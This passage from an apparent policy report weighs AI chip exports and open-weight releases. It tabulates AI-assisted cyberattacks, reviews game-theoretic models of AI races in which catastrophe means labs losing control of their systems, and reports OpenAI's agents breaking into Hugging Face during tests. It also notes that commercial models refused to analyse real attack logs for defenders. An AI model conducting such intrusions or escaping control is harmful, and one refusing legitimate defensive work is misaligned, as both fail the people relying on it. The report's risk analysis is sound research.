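| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored, 2025 | Hosted | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | A few intrusions among about 30 targets | Anthropic |
| State groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, 2025 | Hosted | Help with code, research and phishing | No total | Google |
| Makers of PROMPTSPY, 2026 | Hosted | Operating the victim's phone | No total | ESET, Google |
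| Criminal group, May 2026 | Not identified | Help in writing the exploit | Probably none | Google |
| Russian-speaking operators of exploit_agent, 2026 | Hosted and local | Everything from finding the flaw to launching the attack | Stolen data, number of victims unknown | Google |
| ARTEX users, 2026 | Mostly Chinese models, rented or downloaded | Several stages of each attack | Data on 67,000 people in South Korea; access or attempted access to 2,250 accounts through ConnectWise | FBI |
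| Vapor Panda, Chinese, 2026 | ARTEX, model unknown | Several stages of each attack | About 140 targets breached | CrowdStrike |
| China-linked key thieves, 2026 | Stolen access to hosted models | Finding, testing and pooling keys | Hundreds of targets, number breached unknown | Amazon |
| Thieves and resellers of model access, 2026 | Stolen access to hosted models | Unknown | Up to $1 million in charges for one victim | Google |
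| Distillers of Gemini, reported February 2026 | Distillation | Supplying the answers to copy | None known; Google countered the attempts | Google |

### What the cases say about exports

In six of the table's ten rows, attackers used only hosted models, with access that they bought, stole or used for distillation. Taken at face value, the table suggests that exported chips and open weights are not yet the main route to AI-assisted attacks. All the states named in it are under American chip embargoes, and none of the attackers is known to have used a data center that the US government approved for export.

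The computing power involved supports this reading. At $2.40 an hour, the $1 million in the worst case of stolen access would rent 48 H100s for a year. Qatar's state AI company may receive about 2,000 times as many chips. Criminals can get the use of a few dozen chips without a government's help, so a large exported cluster matters far more to a state that wants to train its own model than to a gang that wants to hack a bank.

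The trade in stolen access also weakens an assumption in Commey's model of open release, which puts casual attackers' chance of finding a substitute for an unreleased AI model near zero. On that assumption, they gain almost all of the AI model's usefulness when its weights are published. A sophisticated adversary has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year at the baseline rates, so publication adds only 39 percent of the AI model's usefulness at that point. But if a casual criminal can buy stolen access to a leading model for a few dollars, open weights add less for that criminal than Commey's model implies, at least until providers make keys harder to steal.

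Exports could still add to this trade, because every company that installs a poorly protected AI service gives thieves another place to steal access. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. Attempts on all other technologies rose by 80 percent. The thieves seem to want cloud passwords and free use of the victims' AI. A poorly secured data center in a country new to running them could supply foreign criminals with AI, even if its owner and the host government do nothing wrong.

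It is too early to judge the export campaign from the record of attacks, or from Epoch AI's list of large models, because many of the chips approved for the Gulf have not arrived yet.

### Who can see which attacker

The recorded cases may understate how often attackers run models on their own machines. A hosted provider can see what its users ask for, but nobody keeps such a record for a model on an attacker's own machine. Anthropic found GTG-1002 among its own users, and Google's Gemini cases came from its own service, so this evidence can only show hosted use.

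Differences in detection and reporting can make the smaller group of attackers look like the larger one. The true ratio of attackers using hosted models to those running models locally equals the recorded ratio multiplied by d_s/d_h, where d_h is the chance that someone detects and reports a hosted attacker and d_s is the same chance for a local one. Suppose the record contains nine hosted cases for every local one, d_h is 20 percent and d_s is 1 percent. The true ratio is then 9 × 0.01/0.20, or 0.45, so local attackers outnumber hosted ones by more than two to one. The values of d_h and d_s are invented because nobody has measured either.

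Evidence from outside the providers' logs looks different. The FBI's findings on attackers' ARTEX installations point mainly to Chinese models, and the exposed server that Google found was connected to both local and hosted models. These are only two sources, and both involve attackers whose machines investigators could examine. Still, they suggest that American hosted models are prominent in the record partly because the record draws on American companies' logs.

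Amazon's decoys had a similar bias in the key-theft campaign, although they don't depend on a provider's logs. They imitated services that give access to AI models, and the attackers' agents sent them requests containing records of the agents' own operations. An attacker who runs a model locally doesn't need to send requests to a stolen service, so the decoys would rarely catch such an attacker.

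The bias also affects the record of damage. A provider that sees an attack early can close the account, which may limit the harm in hosted cases. Cases involving local models mostly come to light after victims have suffered losses. The contrast between GTG-1002's few successes and the thefts in South Korea is therefore poor evidence that hosted models are safer or weaker than local ones.

Google contributed to six of the ten rows. Its reports draw on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response unit, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a security company Google also owns. Investigations of victims' networks help offset the bias of the Gemini logs, but several of these reports share one company's evidence. Public databases don't solve the problem. OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential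 Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, is a machine-written summary of news about another Google report, so treating it as a separate source would count Google's evidence twice.

### Data that would correct the count

Investigators who examine a victim's network or seize an attacker's server could record which model the attacker used and whether it ran locally or at a provider. The FBI may already have much of this information for ARTEX, since each installation needs an address to send its requests to. Publishing the split between local machines, Chinese hosts and American hosts would show how many of these attackers had downloaded a model.

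Investigators could also estimate how many attackers using hosted models escape notice. Suppose they find 30 groups that used one provider's model, and the provider had already caught six of them. The provider's detection rate would then be about 20 percent, as long as those 30 groups were no easier or harder to catch than the rest. This method fails for local models because there is no provider's list to compare with. For those, researchers would need a broad sample of attacks where they could identify the model from the victim's side, perhaps from how its agents write commands and recover from errors.

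Companies that host open-weight models could publish how many accounts they close for hacking, along with their total number of accounts. American export licenses could require such reports from foreign data centers. The November 2026 rule already requires chip sellers to obtain a data center's customer checks in some cases. Reports of misuse from the same data centers would show whether attackers use exported chips.

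## Models of AI races as competitors are added

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how the leading AI developers would behave if more of them competed to be first, which reports of past attacks cannot show. In their models, each developer trades speed against safety, and the modeler looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. In most of these models, risk rises with the number of developers, though how much it rises depends heavily on assumed values. The modelers also assume that every developer is trying to come first, but few buyers of exported AI are trying to do that.

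### A race among n teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams never finish, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

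The value of μ sets how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large the most skilled team usually wins. When μ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

The model also includes how much teams mind a rival's success. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every loser, where e is the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

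Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All teams then face the same problem and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, three things follow:

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The cut changes the result only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. Any given rival is in that position with probability ε/(μ(n − 1)), and there are n − 1 rivals, so n cancels out.
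2. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut gains the team εes/μ.
3. The cut costs ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now has a slightly higher chance of disaster when it does.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n and **s = μ/(en)**. If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues report this equilibrium. The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when en exceeds μ, and 0 otherwise.

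In this model, adding teams raises the risk because each team gains as much as before by cutting corners on safety but is less likely to be the team whose shortcuts affect the outcome. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0 for two teams, 33 percent for three and 60 percent for five.

### What the teams know

If each team knows only its own skill, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A team of skill c chooses a safety level s = c/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = 1 + e(n − 1). The most skilled team still wins. The average risk over all draws of skill is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

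If every team knows everyone's skill, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the gap in skill between them and s the leader's safety level. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. The average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, it is that amount plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

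At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Ignorance is always the safest setting in this model. Armstrong and colleagues thought it realistic in 2013, because researchers knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. It seems less realistic now, because the leading developers publish scores on the same benchmarks and test one another's models within days of release. They still keep their unreleased systems and best methods secret, so their situation probably lies between the last two columns. In those columns, the risk is already large with two teams, and going to five adds 16 to 25 percentage points instead of 60.

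### When an extra team matters little, or helps

When teams have no information, they take full precautions as long as there are no more than μ/e of them. Beyond that number, each new team adds risk, but less than the one before. At μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the third team adds 33 percentage points, the sixth adds 7 and the eleventh adds 2.

Lower enmity can offset the risk from adding teams, because enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product. If a fourth team joins three others while enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.375, the risk stays at 33 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology and merging projects could build trust and so lower enmity. This is the best argument for adoption-first policy within the model, since a government that depends on American chips and profits from American success may mind less if an American company comes first. Nobody has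 measured enmity between governments or companies, so the argument shows only that exports could raise or lower the risk.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a contract in which every developer promises in advance to give away a share of any extremely large profits from AI. This would lower enmity, because losing is less bad when part of the winner's profit goes to causes the losers also value. Suppose five teams know one another's skills, pledge half the prize, and regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the risk of disaster falls from 67 percent to 52 percent. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when competition is most dangerous. However, a winner powerful enough to ignore the courts might still break its promise.

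Extra teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, but rises to 3.8 percent with ten. If the same teams could see one another's skills, the risk would rise from 8 percent with two teams to 19 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging mergers.

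### How fast competing labs go

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and the race ends. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race that takes months. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has its own compute and decides how much of it to use to make models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

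Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability. A catastrophe at any lab, by which Gan means a loss of control over AI, destroys the value of all the labs. But a lab that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

Gan expresses the result as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that a lab requires before it will delay another month. For N labs the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent. If a common rule binds every lab to the same pace, one of them wins the prize regardless, so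 the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and chose κ to make that behavior an equilibrium. The 69 months is a result that changes with these inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasted 36 months, the common rule would stretch it to 84 months.

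The model fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes labs choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, below the 12 percent limit. Gan's argument that the risk in a rushed takeoff should be higher than general estimates is reasonable but hard to check. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because racing labs always have a higher hurdle than coordinated ones as long as arriving early brings a prize.

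### Whether each new lab adds danger

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. Adding a fourth lab then reduces the danger from each of the other three at that pace, and each lab races harder because it bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent for two labs to 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

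Gan also considers the assumption, at least as natural, that each new lab adds its own hazard, which stays the same however many other labs there are. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Labs in a field of five are a little more careful than labs in a field of three, because each has a smaller chance of the prize, but five systems could go wrong instead of three. Total risk rose with each added lab in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, although Gan does not prove that it always must. This version is the better guide to exports, since a new developer in another country would add one more place where a powerful system could escape control.

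*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts part of the pool from safety to speed. A fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for advanced chips in the short run, since a chip shipped to Doha is not available in Texas. It is less accurate over several years, because orders from abroad also pay for new factories.

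Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative but firms keep racing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). If that is right, developers' warnings about AI are poor evidence that they will slow down.

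### Restraint by one lab

The two models differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita's model they slow down too, provided the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, their response depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each lab keeps without winning. With N labs, rivals slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. For three labs the threshold is 3, the value Gan assumed, so rivals would not respond to a small slowdown. If one lab slowed all the way to the coordinated pace, the other two would cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

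This weakens the case for a frontier-first policy that relies on one country's caution, but it also shows the limits of voluntary safety measures. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan models the effect of audits by raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute. In the model, racing labs put everything else into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

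Information about rivals helps labs keep to a slower pace when they can react to one another over time. Gan summarizes *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that face a shared danger and repeatedly choose how fast to advance. The firms can race forever if the danger is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to keep. Armstrong's teams are safer when they know less because they choose once and have no agreement to monitor, whereas firms trying to keep an agreement need to see whether the other side is cheating. A government that wants a slower race therefore has a reason to prefer large clusters to be where inspectors can reach them.

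### Sharing every finding

Gan's most surprising result is that labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately. They then spend on average 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research. Because all labs work from one shared frontier, none can get ahead, and each has the same chance of the prize whatever it does. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward and raises the danger for all of them at once, so a lab that weighs its own gain from speed against the danger gives both their proper weight.

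Part of this slowdown occurs because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race. Without the prize, its labs have almost no reason to improve their AI systems. Real labs that shared everything would still want better systems to sell, so they would probably slow down much less.

Gan gives three reasons why actual releases fall short of the ideal:

- A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does.
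- A lab that keeps some research private can still hope to get ahead with it.
- Foreign rivals can read whatever a lab publishes, and the model contains only labs in one country.

Under Gan's assumptions, even a short delay in publishing restores a good part of the reason to race. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^0.075. A lab that published everything four months late, roughly the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026, would have 1.35 times the odds of each rival that relied on its findings. With two such rivals, its chance of the prize would be 40 percent instead of 33. With an eight-month delay, it would be 48 percent.

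Open-weight releases also share less than Gan's model requires. A company that posts an AI system's parameters gives others the finished product, often without the data or the failed experiments behind it. Downloading Kimi K3 greatly helps a fine-tuner, but it does not bring every laboratory to the same frontier. The American leaders keep their best work private while Chinese firms publish theirs, so current conditions do not test Gan's result.

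The result also does not cover misuse. In the model, catastrophe comes from labs losing control of their own systems, and published findings create no danger in anyone else's hands. The result supports the claim that secrecy about capability research helps make racing worthwhile, but it is not evidence that exporting open-weight models is safe.

### What people did in an experimental race

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. In a series of papers from 2019 onward, Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy the strategies of more successful firms. Bova and colleagues report that firms in these evolutionary models often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason to follow them.

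In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. They also earned 1 unit each that round if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

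The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

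People chose Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent at both 60 and 90 percent. Contrary to two predictions registered in advance, neither raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent nor a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, made a measurable difference. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

The payoffs explain part of this. When the maximum setback risk was 10 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each over nine rounds, slightly more than the 59 that two always-Safe players would get. When the maximum was 90 percent, two always-Unsafe players could expect about 7 each. But even then, a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds would beat an always-Safe rival with a setback risk of only 10 percent, and could expect about 99 units.

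After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times higher if the opponent had just done so. In a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline level of recklessness, the odds were only 1.3 times higher, which was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent matching may have arisen because some pairs were more reckless throughout.

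The effect named in the paper's title is weaker still. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This increase was barely significant when the researchers controlled for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.11). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, by the paper's estimate, slightly less likely to choose it again if they were behind.

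The researchers then fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. The model reproduces the broad differences between the groups. But in the best-fitting version, players hardly respond to success. If another strategy earns 10 units more, a player switches to it with a probability of about 52 percent, barely above chance. The fit therefore provides little evidence about whether competition selects for recklessness.

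The experiment included only two-player races, so it provides no evidence on the effect of adding competitors. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, while the danger in Armstrong's and Gan's models falls on everyone. At most, the experiment makes it plausible that people match a rival's recklessness in a game with stakes of a couple of pounds.

### Which actors the models describe

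In Armstrong's model, going from three teams to five raises the risk from 33 to 60 percent because each new team draws its skill from the same range as the others, so it is as likely to win as any of them. This assumption fits frontier developers and perhaps the strongest followers on the ladder of actors set out earlier. Actors lower on the ladder are not trying to come first, so they do not increase the number of teams in the model, however many are added.

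Most followers should not be counted as competitors either. Even with its full allocation of chips, Qatar's QAI would probably be well behind the largest training runs by late 2028. When teams in the race model know one another's skills, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A newcomer in eighth place does not change that lead, so it does not change the risk in the model, whatever it can do with its own AI systems. Estimating the harm that many such actors might cause independently requires a different kind of model.

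By this logic, chips sold to the runner-up matter far more than chips sold to newcomers. If e = 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead of its nearest rival, it chooses s = 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. If exports help the rival halve the gap, s falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. Chinese developers are much closer to the American frontier than any developer in the Gulf, so the legal sales of H200 chips to China could do more to intensify a race than the whole Qatari order.

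Applying these models to the United States and China assumes that China is racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race that might still be avoidable. If they are right, the models describe rivalry among American companies better than rivalry between the two countries. Chinese firms could still race even if their government does not, since they compete for customers with the same kind of product.

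*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models races between states. Fernández Domingos and Han cite it among the work that traces risky deployment to strategic competition and to what rivals know. Governments may feel more enmity toward their rivals than companies do, and may have fewer ways to merge. Armstrong and colleagues leave out cases where enmity, e, exceeds 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some governments may see a hostile state's victory that way.

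Exports could also intensify a race without adding anyone to it. In Gan's model, the prize includes the commercial benefits of leading, and a policy of worldwide adoption aims to make American leadership more valuable. If the prize's share of the industry's value rose from 50 to 75 percent, three labs in the model would spend 95 percent of their compute on research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 81 percent. If the share fell to 25 percent, the probability would be 49 percent. Foreign sales would therefore strengthen the incentive to race if they went mostly to the leader, but would leave it unchanged if they enriched every lab equally.

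The revenue from exports also buys more compute. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, they also make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, because firms can pay for safety as well as speed, but above that number they make it more dangerous. The critical number depends on assumed values for the prize and the danger, so the model doesn't show whether today's handful of leading developers is above or below it.

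## Models of many independent actors and of the time to prepare

Actors that are not racing to build the first powerful AI can still add to the danger, because each one is another place where an accident, a theft or an attack can begin. Examples are a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and a gang that rents one to write fraudulent emails.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each of n actors has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and the actors do not affect one another. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, five actors create a risk of 5 percent a year, and fifty create a risk of 39 percent. Adding years raises the risk in the same way as adding actors, so five actors who keep the capability for ten years also create a risk of 39 percent over the decade.

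Nobody has measured p for any AI capability. If p is 0.01 percent, fifty actors create a yearly risk of only about 0.5 percent. The formula shows how risk grows with the number of actors, but not how large the risk is.

When actors pose different risks, the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of their individual risks, as long as each is small. Ten governments at 1 percent each create about the same total risk, a little under 10 percent, as 10,000 individuals at 0.001 percent each. Open-weight models can therefore add significantly to the total risk even if nearly everyone who downloads them is harmless.

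A few actors may account for most of the danger. Suppose 48 of the fifty each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and the other two each have a risk of 10 percent. The combined risk is 23 percent. Keeping the capability from the two dangerous actors would cut it to 5 percent, while keeping it from the 48 safer ones would cut it only to 19 percent. A government that screens buyers well could therefore export widely with little loss of safety, provided it can identify the dangerous buyers and they do not get the capability some other way. But a coup or a theft can turn a safe buyer into a dangerous one, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot screen anyone.

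The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because many actors run copies of the same few models. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being harmless in everyone's hands and a 10 percent chance of giving every holder a 10 percent yearly risk of causing a disaster. The average risk per actor is 1 percent a year, but the chance of at least one disaster a year among fifty actors is 10 percent, compared with 39 percent if their risks were independent. The expected number of disasters is one every two years either way, because there would be about five a year if the model is dangerous.

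Halving the number of actors from 50 to 25 cuts the yearly risk from 39 to 22 percent. Halving each actor's chance of causing a disaster has the same effect. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue for more work on reducing the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread. They think that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks useful applications.

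### When the most optimistic actor decides

More actors can also make a bad decision more likely, even when all of them are careful and mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe cases where any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and acts if the estimate is positive. Some overestimate the value and some underestimate it, but the action happens if even one estimate is positive. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

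The decision to publish a model's weights fits this description. Suppose several companies hold equally capable models, and each asks only whether publishing would do more good than harm. If one company thinks it would, everyone gets the weights, even if all the others decide against publishing.

Let V be the action's true value, and let each member's estimate be V plus a random error. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each member has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one of N members does so is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, with p = 16 percent, which is about 50 percent for four members.

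| True value of the action | 1 member | 4 members | 10 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | 50% | 82% | Over 99% |
| −2 (more harmful) | 2% | 9% | 21% | 68% |
| −3 (very harmful) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 7% |

The table also shows that a group of four or ten is still unlikely to include anyone who takes an action so harmful that hardly anyone could mistake it for a good one. The curse is strongest for close calls, and releasing a model that helps both attackers and defenders is often one.

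Members can offset the curse by requiring a larger apparent benefit before they act. In one of the paper's examples, where an action is as likely to be good as bad, four members do best if each acts only when they estimate its value to be above 1. If the true value is −1, this lowers the chance that somebody acts from 50 to 9 percent. If it is +1, the chance falls only from almost 100 to 94 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, tries to correct the common mistake of treating the curse as a flaw in collective action by agents of any kind.

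Bostrom and colleagues also recommend sharing evidence, holding a vote, or deferring to existing laws and institutions. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. Deferring to national law does not work when the actors are in different countries, because the government with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it. Treaties that every party must ratify have the same problem, since one sufficiently pessimistic government can block them.

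*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises the objection to its own advice that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the majority. One of its examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disagreed. The paper replies that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a strong social bias against independent action may once have balanced the curse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up the paper's concession that defying the majority has often led to progress.

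The model probably overstates the effect for AI in one way, because it treats developers' errors as independent. Developers read the same test results, and ten companies that make the same mistake are no more likely to publish than one. But the model also leaves out self-interest, which probably makes it understate the effect, because a company that gains customers by publishing has a reason to overestimate the public benefit.

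### What withholding a model delays

The curse concerns whether someone publishes. Whether publishing does harm depends on who could have obtained a comparable AI model anyway, and Commey's model of release, introduced earlier, describes this dependence. Publication gives an actor something new only if it has not yet found a substitute. If substitutes arrive at a yearly rate λ, the chance of still lacking one after t years is e^(−λt), so publication adds, on average, that fraction of the AI model's usefulness.

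| Group | Yearly rate of finding a substitute | Share added after one year | Share added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Casual attackers | Near 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

At these assumed rates, publishing helps defenders more than it helps the most capable attackers, though casual attackers gain the most. If defenders instead found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, publishing would add 0.82 of the model's usefulness to adversaries after one year and only 0.22 to defenders.

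Over the long run, withholding a model takes away only part of each group's use of it. Commey discounts later years at 35 percent a year, so a group that finds substitutes at rate λ loses 0.35/(λ + 0.35) of its discounted time with the model. Sophisticated adversaries lose 27 percent and defenders lose 33 percent. Restriction is thus a poor way to stop a capable state, and its main security benefit is that it stops casual misuse and avoids an irreversible release.

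The model compares four policies: access only through the developer; early access for selected defenders followed by publication; publication with safeguards; and publication with almost no safeguards. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its expected harm and a penalty for irreversibility. The harm has two parts, casual misuse and a term that grows at an increasing rate as attackers' abilities pull ahead of defenders'.

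In the baseline, early access for defenders scores best at −1.07, just ahead of publication with safeguards at −1.11. Access only through the developer scores −1.46, and publication with almost no safeguards scores −1.96. The units have no everyday meaning. The best period of early access is 1.72 years, close to the two-year limit that Commey set.

Changing the assumptions changes the winner:

- Controlled access wins when casual misuse does great harm and adversaries find substitutes slowly.
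- Early access for defenders wins when misuse is fairly serious but defenders still need the model widely.
- Publication with safeguards wins at moderate levels of misuse, and more often as adversaries find substitutes faster.
- Publication with almost no safeguards wins only when there is very little misuse to deter.

Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publication with few safeguards in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access came out best in 32 percent of combinations, almost the same as publication with safeguards at 33 percent. With a narrower range, controlled access came out best in 8 percent.

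The paper reaches no general conclusion because nobody has measured how long adversaries or defenders take to obtain a substitute, how many attackers would be able to act only if the model were openly released, or how quickly defenders use access to a model to build working protection. It can still help with an individual release decision by showing which of these quantities would change the answer.

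One incident suggests that defenders sometimes do lack access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, but the commercial models it tried refused to process the real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with its own copy of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Commey notes that nobody compared the models under the same conditions, so the case does not show how often such refusals happen or how much the open model helped.

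Early access helps only if defenders act before the time runs out. Suppose selected defenders finish installing protection at a yearly rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the developer publishes after τ years. The chance that a typical defender is ready first is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

At the baseline rate of 2.5, a defender takes about five months on average to install protection. With a year of early access, the defender has a 70 percent chance of being ready first. If installation takes two years on average, the chance falls to 26 percent, so a year of secrecy does little for a hospital that cannot afford to replace its software.

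### Stopping the spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang made a prominent case for nonproliferation in a 2025 paper. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, treats the paper as an unusually clear statement of a common argument. According to this argument, AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. Some people will try, society cannot yet reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions, so governments must keep such models away from people who would misuse them.

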